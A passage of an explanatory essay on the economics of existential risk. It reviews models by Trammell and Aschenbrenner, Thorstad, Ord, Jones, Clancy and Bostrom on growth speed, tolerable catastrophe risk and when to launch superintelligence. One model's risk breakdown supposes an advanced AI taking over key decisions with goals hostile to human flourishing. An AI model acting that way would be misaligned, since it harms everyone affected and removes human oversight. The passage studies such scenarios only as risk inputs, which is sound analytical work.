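All this depends on people buying the safety that would make them better off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this. It also considers hazard rates that simply rise with consumption, either slowly and without limit or up to a ceiling. In either case, a civilization whose consumption keeps growing never becomes safe, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

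### When the safeguards do not speed up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about speed applies only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. They give a case in which part of it doesn't. Suppose the hazard rate is A × s, where s falls as safeguards improve, and safeguards improve with time regardless of technology. For example, people might need years to negotiate treaties or build competent regulators, however quickly their laboratories work. If s falls as 1/(1 + t)², the same technology becomes less dangerous over time.

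| How technology grows | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1 | 1 | 37 per cent |
| As the square root of 1 + t | 2 | 14 per cent |
| As (1 + t)^1.5 | Infinite | 0 |

In this case, acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 14 per cent to zero, because technology becomes dangerous faster than safeguards can compensate. Civilization would do best to stop development, since its safeguards would keep improving during the pause.

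In Gan's model of a company developing advanced AI, delay lowers risk only because safeguards improve in the meantime. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and doing safety research. If it develops its AI at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If it instead starts with safety research alone and then follows the same development path a year late, the chance can fall to 8 per cent. The company's computing power grows during the delay, so it can then follow that path with a smaller share of its computing power and continue safety research.

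Gan's result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, the most advanced AI would start out about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows. Bringing it within the limit means halving the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if each halving takes 2.9 months of research, or almost three years if research is half as productive. A pause in which the company did no safety research would only expose people to the existing AI for longer.

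Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to this kind of case that policy does not have to follow a fixed timetable. If people respond to dangerous technology by spending more on safety, speeding up technology also speeds up the safeguards. This argument is reasonable for safeguards that money can buy quickly, but less so for trust between rival countries or experience with a new technology.

### When each step carries the danger

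Now suppose that a civilization has to take ten steps to reach safety, and each brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent.

If development takes ten steps and each carries a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6 per cent whether the steps take ten years or a thousand. The economist Charles Jones calls this kind of development "Russian roulette", and in his models speed makes no difference to the total. The total would be 3 per cent for a civilization that stopped after three steps and was safe from then on.

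Speed can affect transition risk if taking steps close together makes them more or less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the rate at which technology advances. Advancing through the same range of technology twice as fast then multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). If the risk at the slower speed is 9.5 per cent, the results are as follows.

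| ζ | Risk if civilization crosses twice as fast |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 4.9 per cent |
| 0.5 | 6.8 per cent |
| 1 (speed makes no difference) | 9.5 per cent |
| 2 | 18.1 per cent |

A value above 1 seems plausible when attention is scarce. If the same few experts have to examine two new technologies at once, they may miss a flaw in each that they would have caught if they had examined them one at a time.

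A value of ζ below 1 would be plausible if one precaution could protect against several experiments at once. For instance, testing sewage for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are working with dangerous microbes. Running two risky experiments one after the other therefore means paying for the tests for twice as long as running them together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, for this reason, a brief acceleration can lower transition risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, once society is paying for safety.

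They admit that their formula exaggerates this advantage, because each laboratory needs its own protective equipment and running two at once doesn't reduce the amount needed. They conclude only that faster development could raise or lower transition risk, and that a sensible policy response can change which of these happens.

### The safest speed

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus more on finding the speed of growth that minimizes total risk, which they argue is "typically positive and may easily be high". The 2024 abstract had said that acceleration across all sectors reduces risk, and that it typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration is itself dangerous. The newer framing is clearer because it allows for the possibility that growth is already faster than the safest speed.

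2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes the central point that if bunching experiments together makes them more dangerous overall, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk. The best speed can then be finite, and it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose a dangerous period lasts T years, with a state hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a cumulative transition risk of 2.5/T, so that halving the time doubles the transition risk. The total risk is then 0.001 × T + 2.5/T.

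| Years taken | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 40 per cent |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 12 per cent |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 10 per cent |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 12 per cent |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 23 per cent |

Total risk here is lowest if the transition takes 50 years. If the state hazard were a quarter as large, the best time would be 100 years. Deciding whether to speed up therefore requires estimates of the risk of delay, the risk of haste, and the current speed. Two people who accept the theory could still disagree about what to do because one thinks the transition will take 100 years at the current speed and the other thinks it will take 10.

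2PM goes much further and says that risk is "outrun", and that slowing technological progress usually makes civilization less likely to survive. That doesn't follow from the safest speed being above zero, which shows only that stopping forever is a mistake. In the table, a civilization that took 50 years to cross instead of 10 would more than halve its risk.

When growth is slower than the safest speed, speeding it up lets people consume more and makes them safer, so they have no reason to hold back. The hard question of how much risk to accept for a better future arises only when growth is faster than the safest speed.

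### Whether the dangerous period will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for a period in which a civilization has become powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit the danger. If humanity is in such a period and will be safe after it, getting through it is enormously valuable. But the dangers may continue.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this. He starts with a simple model, which he takes from Toby Ord, in which each century has the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the centuries to come is

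v × (1 − r) / r.

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

In this model, halving the risk in the present century is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Halving a higher risk saves more people from dying now, but those people have less of a future to look forward to. The value of any other proportional cut is also the same whatever the starting risk, and even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century. Permanently halving the risk, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent in every century, raises the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

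Thorstad concludes that the case for making existential risk reduction an overwhelming priority is weaker if the risk is very high than if it is low. A high risk weakens the case less if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

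He compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad considers several reasons for expecting the danger to pass soon and finds none of them convincing. One, from Sagan, is that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that people will be safer when their wisdom catches up. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained what this wisdom would consist of, why it should grow so much, or how it would cut risk by the required factor of 200, from 20 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent.

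Ord makes the idea more specific by comparing humanity to a young person who will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad doubts these would be enough. Some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united humanity would protect at most 20 times as many people as they do and have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. He also thinks voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

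The point about unity is weaker than it looks, because countries often take risks out of fear of each other, not because they care about too few people. In Bostrom's example of the safe first strike, both sides could value survival highly and still attack. If unity removed that fear, it could reduce the danger by far more than a factor of 20. That would only make unity useful, though, and Thorstad is right that there is little reason to expect it soon.

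He also doubts that settling space would end the danger, since it would mainly help against natural disasters. Ord estimates the existential risk this century at one in ten thousand from natural causes and one in six in total.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But he objects that danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model comes from consumption, whereas most people worried about existential risk worry about technology. People could learn how to make a deadlier virus even if consumption stopped growing. He adds that safety research can be dangerous too, as with asteroid deflection. Countries may also spend too little on safety, because each pays for its own efforts while the whole world shares the benefit.

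Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, and they offer their model as one. They believe the 2024 version survives Thorstad's criticism. It does deal with his first objection, since technology raises the hazard rate directly in that version. His objection about dangerous safety research is harder to answer. The model assumes that β is greater than α, which guarantees that people can always reduce risk by spending the gains from growth on safety. If that assumption is false, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to nothing. The assumption would fail, for example, in a world where every defence created an equally dangerous weapon.

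They also don't show that countries will buy enough safety. They say slower development would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of getting richer sooner. That is true when the danger is state risk, but such a failure isn't hard to imagine. They cite work arguing that governments currently spend far too little on existential risk, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

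Two readers of *Summary* (Harris 2023), a short account of Thorstad's paper, raised further objections. Wei Dai asked what could cause a 10 per cent risk in every century forever. Dai argued that a technologically mature civilization would know about every possible weapon and could build defences against them, so no new weapon could surprise it. The danger would last only if some threat had no affordable defence, and Dai guessed that the chance of this was perhaps 20 per cent. Larks objected that Thorstad had set aside the main reason people expect the danger to end, which is that advanced AI might manage the other risks. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but says it raises too many questions for one paper.

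Thorstad's case is a good reason to doubt that safety is coming soon, but not to be nearly certain that it isn't, and even a small chance of safety can matter a great deal. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent a century, the future is worth about 641 centuries. Someone who gives this a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent, should value the future at about 68 centuries, with almost all of that value coming from the unlikely case.

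### What lasting danger does to the value of new options

Thorstad discusses the value of safety, but the same calculation applies to anything that would improve the future. A capability that doubled the value of every century from now on would add the equivalent of four centuries at a constant risk of 20 per cent, and 999 centuries at a constant risk of 0.1 per cent.

Options that take a long time to arrive lose even more of their expected value. If existential risk stays at 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 51 per cent chance of surviving three centuries, an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Filling the galaxy with flourishing lives would therefore have little expected value if it took five thousand years to begin.

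The break-even test implied that a civilization with poor prospects can accept more added risk for the same benefit. The difference is large when the added risk is permanent. Suppose the capability doubles the value of every century but raises the risk in each one. If the risk is already 20 per cent, the capability is worth having as long as the new risk is below 33 per cent, an increase of 13 percentage points. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the new risk must stay below 0.2 per cent.

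## How much risk greater prosperity can justify

People who want faster progress usually want better medicine and higher incomes to arrive sooner, and rarely expect it to double the value of every century. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if science, the economy, moral norms and everything else that shapes the quality of life moved one year ahead of schedule and stayed there. People in each later year would live as well as people would otherwise have lived a year afterwards. Life has generally been getting better, so they would usually be better off, but Ord points out that whether the advance is a gain overall depends on how humanity ends.

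### Whether the end comes sooner too

Suppose a year of life for everyone is worth 1 now and will be worth 10 by the time humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, then moving progress forward by a year lets humanity skip a year worth 1 and get an extra year worth 10, for a gain of 9.

But progress may also bring humanity's end forward. If humanity is going to destroy itself soon after it invents a certain weapon, advancing progress by a year means that both the invention and the end come a year earlier. Humanity still skips a year worth 1, and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

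Progress would not affect the date of an asteroid impact, but it could hasten the end of civilization through nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy. The same reasoning applies to a permanent tyranny if progress affects when it begins.

Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because their models often let progress continue forever. If progress never ends, there is always a better year to bring forward. He finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme, because each year's people receive benefits borrowed from the next year's.

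Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. Moving progress forward by a year has an expected value of 10p − 1, where p is the chance that the end has a fixed date, so in this example it is worthwhile if p is above 10 per cent. The more the final years improve on the present, the lower this threshold is. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

A third possibility is that humanity mainly faces state risk, so skipping a year also skips that year's risk. Let δ be the risk in the skipped year and V the expected value of everything after it, measured in present years. The gain is δ × V − 1. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, moving progress forward is worthwhile if the rest of the future is worth more than a thousand present years.

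Ord answers several defenses of the simpler argument. One is to discount the future, so that getting good things sooner is worth more than getting more of them. He replies that this defends progress only by caring less about the people who will bear the loss. Another is that progress protects humanity from natural disasters. It does, but the fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below one in a thousand per century, and progress seems to have introduced larger risks.

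Another argument for growth is that society becomes unstable without steady growth. Ord finds this plausible, but it would justify speeding up an economy that grows at 2 per cent a year and perhaps not one that already grows at 5 per cent. The benefits of the safest kinds of progress also don't show that progress in general is good. If advancing everything is harmful and advancing some things is good, advancing the rest must be more harmful than advancing everything.

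None of this shows that ending progress would be better. Ord compares progress with the same progress happening slightly earlier, whereas a civilization that ended all progress would lose every future improvement.

### What a richer year is worth

The 10 per cent figure assumes that the final years will be ten times as good as the present ones, which is not the same as ten times as rich. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a way to work out the difference.

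Economists estimate the value of life from the risks that people accept for money. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumed about $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth about six times a year's consumption.

How much further consumption is worth depends on how quickly its value falls as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, and it is γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year, so that value can grow without limit. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling.

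The table sets present consumption at 1 and the present value of a year at 6, to match Jones's estimate.

| Consumption | Value of a year if γ = 1 | Value of a year if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.90 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.00 |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make a year only a sixth better than it is now, and Ord's defence of faster progress looks much weaker. If final years are worth 7 and present years 6, speeding up progress by a year is worthwhile only if there is more than a 6/7 chance, or about 86 per cent, that doing so wouldn't also bring forward humanity's end.

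In Jones's simplest model, people can use an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. When they stop using it, they keep what they have gained and the danger ends. For the average American, a 1 per cent chance of death is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, so another year of use is worth the risk. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

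| γ | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the present level | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 per cent |

So people who agree about the danger could accept a total risk of one in three or one in fifty, depending on how much they value extra wealth. The answer depends just as much on the danger itself. If each year of using the AI carries a 2 per cent chance of killing everybody, that risk is as bad for the average American as losing 12 per cent of consumption. The AI adds only 10 per cent, so nobody at that level of consumption should start using it. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

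Poorer people have more to gain. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. A 2 per cent risk is then as bad for them as losing 5 per cent of their consumption, so they would want to take it for the same 10 per cent gain that the average American should refuse. Both would face the same risk of extinction, whoever made the decision.

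### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, there is some chance that everybody dies at once. If people survive, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in each case.

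| γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 93 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 27 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 27 per cent |

The 7.1 per cent figure is easy to check. If γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 7, so a year without it is worth a seventh less, or 14 per cent. Ordinary growth would gradually close that gap anyway, which halves the loss to about 7 per cent with the discounting that Jones uses.

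If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly assume values above 1.

Longer lives raise the tolerable risk so much because the value of extra years, unlike that of extra wealth, has no ceiling. A second century of life can be as good as the first. In the model, deaths and discounting together reduce the weight of the future by 2 per cent a year, so a constant stream of good years is worth as much as 50 years at full weight. Halving the death rate lowers the annual reduction to 1.5 per cent and raises the stream's worth to 67 years. By the break-even test, that alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent.

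Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the tolerable risk. When Jones discounts the future much less, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if γ is 2, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 91 per cent.

That last figure depends heavily on population. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the number of births each year is constant, and doubling lifespans, which also doubles the population, justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. If shortages of food or space limited the population instead, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and the total years lived might not rise at all. An impersonal evaluator would then have much less reason to gamble, although people already alive could still gain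 a great deal.

The low cut-offs for consumption also apply only to getting more of what money already buys. Some of the options that interest Bostrom, such as much greater mental abilities, might improve life in ways that economists can learn little about from present spending.

Jones's model leaves out two other considerations that favour caution. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and many would disagree. It also offers only a choice between using AI now and never using it, though Jones notes that waiting may be better if research can lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that builds on his model, finds in its corrected 2025 results that a pause is best in some cases.

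### When risk aversion passes one

*The Economics of p(doom)* applies similar reasoning to AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It separates four uncertainties: whether such AI arrives, whether it takes over the most important decisions, whether its goals then conflict with human flourishing, and, if they don't at first, whether it fails to correct them when circumstances change. Calling these probabilities p₁ to p₄, the chance of catastrophe is

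p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each is 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent. People with very different beliefs can reach the same total. One may think AI will probably never take over, while another expects a takeover but trusts the AI's goals. They would also expect different benefits, since in this model the fastest growth requires a takeover.

The paper then considers how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept to raise growth from 1.75 per cent a year to 30 per cent, assuming a discount rate of 3 per cent. It calls γ "risk aversion", because people who get little from extra wealth also dislike gambling with the wealth they have.

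| γ | Largest tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 per cent |
| 2 | About 0.001 per cent |

The acceptable risk falls sharply as γ rises from 1 to 1.5, partly because of the ceiling. But the fall is far steeper than in Jones's results, where a risk of several per cent is still acceptable when γ is 2. The difference comes from how close people already are to the ceiling.

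*The Economics of p(doom)* measures consumption in multiples of the level at which life is worth no more than death. Setting present consumption at about 47,000 times that level reproduces its results. If γ is 1.5, this means that people already have more than 99 per cent of the value that any amount of consumption could give them, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. Jones estimated that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Using his estimate in the same calculation raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

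The paper is therefore right that the answer changes greatly once γ passes 1, but its very low cut-offs are not a reliable guide to the size of that change, because they rest on the assumption that people value their lives far more highly than their ordinary choices suggest.

Lowering the discount rate from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises the tolerable risk from 34 to 88 per cent if γ is 1, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent if γ is 1.5. The tolerable risk rises in the first case because the gap between the richer future and the poorer one keeps widening. If γ is 1.5, utility has a ceiling, and a slowly growing civilization eventually gets almost as close to it as a fast-growing one, so a patient planner has little reason to accept risk for faster growth.

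The paper also considers later catastrophes. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it was at least 196 years away. This is consistent with the limit of 0.28 per cent, because at a 3 per cent discount rate everything after 196 years counts for only about 0.28 per cent of the total. Someone who thinks distant lives matter as much as present ones should reject both figures.

If the danger instead keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner never accepts it. But the AI in this scenario does nothing to reduce the danger, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a richer society to buy more safety.

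### Paying to make the risk smaller

A risk can be worth taking and still be too large if people could reduce it at a reasonable price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer.

He starts from the premise that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them.

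How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In his main example, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction in ten years' time. Safety work can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its output on safety every year for the ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent.

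These figures use a γ of 2. At that value, people in Jones's earlier model would accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. A 1 per cent risk is well below that limit, but people should still give up almost a sixth of their income to reduce it. The results differ because the earlier model did not include the option of making the AI safer.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. According to Gilson (2026), the best level of spending on AI safety averaged slightly more than 8 per cent of output, but it was zero in about a third of cases, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little good. The average is therefore a poor guide for anyone who doubts that money can make AI safer. The average does not depend on concern for the distant future, since Jones counts only the lives of people who already exist.

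*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that, with γ at 1 and growth of 30 per cent, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because an economy growing that fast becomes eight times larger in about seven years. In effect, people would consume each year what they could otherwise have consumed about seven years earlier.

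### What an extra year of science does

Answering Ord's question about moving progress forward by a year requires estimates of both the benefit and the danger. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) estimates the benefit of science and the danger from engineered pandemics. Clancy was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, which funds scientific research, and wanted to know whether funders should try to speed science up.

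Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause eventually leaves incomes about 0.25 per cent lower than they would have been and sets back medical progress by about seven months. These losses arrive slowly because, he estimates, a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world.

The pause also has a benefit. Clancy assumes that in about 15 years, small groups will be able to make viruses deadlier than any in nature, and that a year without science would delay this by a year. After that date, in his model, an extra fraction d of the population dies each year. He gives later effects less weight because he estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a useful guide.

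A simplified version shows where his answer comes from. A parent expects a child to be born just as the danger begins, and a grandchild later. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, which has probability d of killing the child. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The grandchild gets about 0.125 per cent more out of life through higher income and 0.26 per cent more through better health. These gains equal the expected loss when d is about 0.19 per cent.

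The full model gives a break-even death rate of 0.15 per cent a year, or 0.13 per cent if medical gains become harder to achieve over time. A rate of 0.15 per cent is about one and a half times the Covid-19 deaths of 2021, every year. If engineered viruses would kill fewer people than that, and could not end civilization, faster science is worth the danger.

### The tournament

Clancy takes estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people answered 59 questions. About half were specialists in the relevant risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had done well at predicting events over shorter periods. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them after talking with their own group, again after debating the other group, and once more after seeing other teams' arguments. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

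The organizers offered prizes for accurate answers to questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can score the forecasts about 2100 for decades, so participants could also win prizes for predicting what the others would say.

Superforecasters and experts still disagreed after debate. The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent, and the median expert put it at about 10 per cent. Clancy used these and other answers to calculate the implied yearly risks.

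| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths, as a share of the population each year | 0.0021 per cent | 0.0385 per cent |
| Chance of extinction each year | 0.00016 per cent | 0.023 per cent |
| Value of the long-term future above which a pause is better, in years of the world's present welfare | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

The experts' figure is roughly 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction. Both sets of figures depend on Clancy's assumptions, for instance that a pandemic that kills 1 to 10 per cent of people kills 2 per cent on average. The expert figures also come from only 14 biosecurity specialists.

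For ordinary deaths, the break-even rate is about four times what the experts expect and more than 70 times what the superforecasters expect, so science does more good than harm under either forecast.

Extinction is different because it would also prevent everything that would have come afterwards. On the superforecasters' figures, with the more cautious view of medical progress, an extra year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present welfare but adds a 0.00016 per cent chance of losing the long-term future. The benefit and the risk balance if that future is worth 19,000 years like the present one. On the experts' figures, the benefit is about eight days and the added risk is far larger, so the two balance if the future is worth only 95 such years.

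Almost everyone who hopes that civilization will last would value its future at more than 95 years. Whether its value reaches the higher threshold of 19,000 years is harder to judge. Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent a century would make the future worth only four centuries, far too little to justify a pause if the superforecasters' figures are right. But someone who gives even a very small chance to billions of years of life throughout the galaxy would easily reach the threshold, and better forecasts of pandemics would not settle that disagreement.

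### Which forecasts to believe

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. People who were better at predicting others' answers, and so perhaps understood the arguments better, tended to expect less danger. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the bottom fifth put it at 7 per cent.

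He also suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants most worried about AI were over ten times as worried as the least worried third about natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have little to do with AI.

The experts' past record provides a little more evidence. In a 2014 report, specialists estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, and there was apparently one.

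These are reasonable grounds for leaning towards the superforecasters, but not for putting much trust in their extinction figure. The two groups disagree about whether the yearly chance of extinction is nearer one in 4,000 or one in 600,000. People learn little about telling such small probabilities apart from forecasting ordinary events well over a few years. Predicting other people's opinions is also a different skill from predicting pandemics.

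Clancy adds two more reasons for optimism. The dangerous discoveries may already have been made, in which case pausing science would not delay the danger. And faster science might produce defences sooner. He gives each an even chance, which leaves about a 6 per cent chance that the experts are right and that faster science makes extinction more likely. He concludes that funders should usually promote science and reduce its dangers as separate goals.

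Even if there were only a 6 per cent chance that the experts' extinction risk applied, and science otherwise had no effect on extinction, a pause would be better for anyone who valued the long-term future at more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. Clancy acknowledges that losses in the bad cases could outweigh gains in the rest, but he is reluctant to base a decision on models that go so far beyond past experience.

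The calculation would change if faster science also made the dangerous period safer. In Clancy's model that period lasts about 50 years on average, so an extra year adds about 2 per cent to the total danger. To offset this, science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2 per cent. He estimates that a year of science normally reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 per cent, but governments and researchers might respond much faster to an engineered pandemic that humanity had survived.

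## Bostrom's 2026 case for accepting risk on behalf of people now alive

Clancy's results depend on how much the long-term future is worth, but someone who counts only people now alive can ignore that question. People now alive still face a trade-off, because many of them will die of old age or disease while waiting for a new capability to become safe. Bostrom (2026) analyzes this trade-off for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

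About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want superintelligence banned worldwide and say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since most people now alive have only a few decades left.

He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. He rejects comparisons with Russian roulette, which a healthy person can survive by refusing to play. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years, and without it they have perhaps several months. The patient might do well to wait a little if a better surgeon will soon be available.

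### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If it succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, and stays there, so people live another 1,400 years on average.

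Launching with a risk x of failure raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the largest tolerable risk is about 97 per cent. This is the break-even test again, with years of life as the measure of value. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are how good a year of life is before and after. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and made them no better, the limit would be 33 per cent.

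Bostrom points out that x is the chance of human extinction. An AI with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher.

But some failures could be worse than extinction. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that large numbers of people could end up in inescapable servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the tolerable risk would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent.

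### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's next model, people can delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and suppose that safety work reduces it by the same fraction every year. After t years the risk is p₀ × e^(−rt), where r is about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth of itself each year. The average person's remaining life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

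The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years afterwards, multiplied by the chance of being alive at the launch and the chance that it succeeds. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the formula gives a p* of 18.6 per cent. The risk would fall to that level after 8.1 months. The table shows p* for other rates of progress, along with Bostrom's best waiting times.

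| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 per cent | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
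| 90 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

People wait only a short time if safety work is very fast, because the job is soon done. They may also launch early if it is very slow, because they would die before it helped them much. At 1 per cent a year, they should launch at any risk below 69 per cent. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. (One of Bostrom's entries is wrong, as a forum reader found. With an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, and he lists 14.3.)

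### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. Each row of the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

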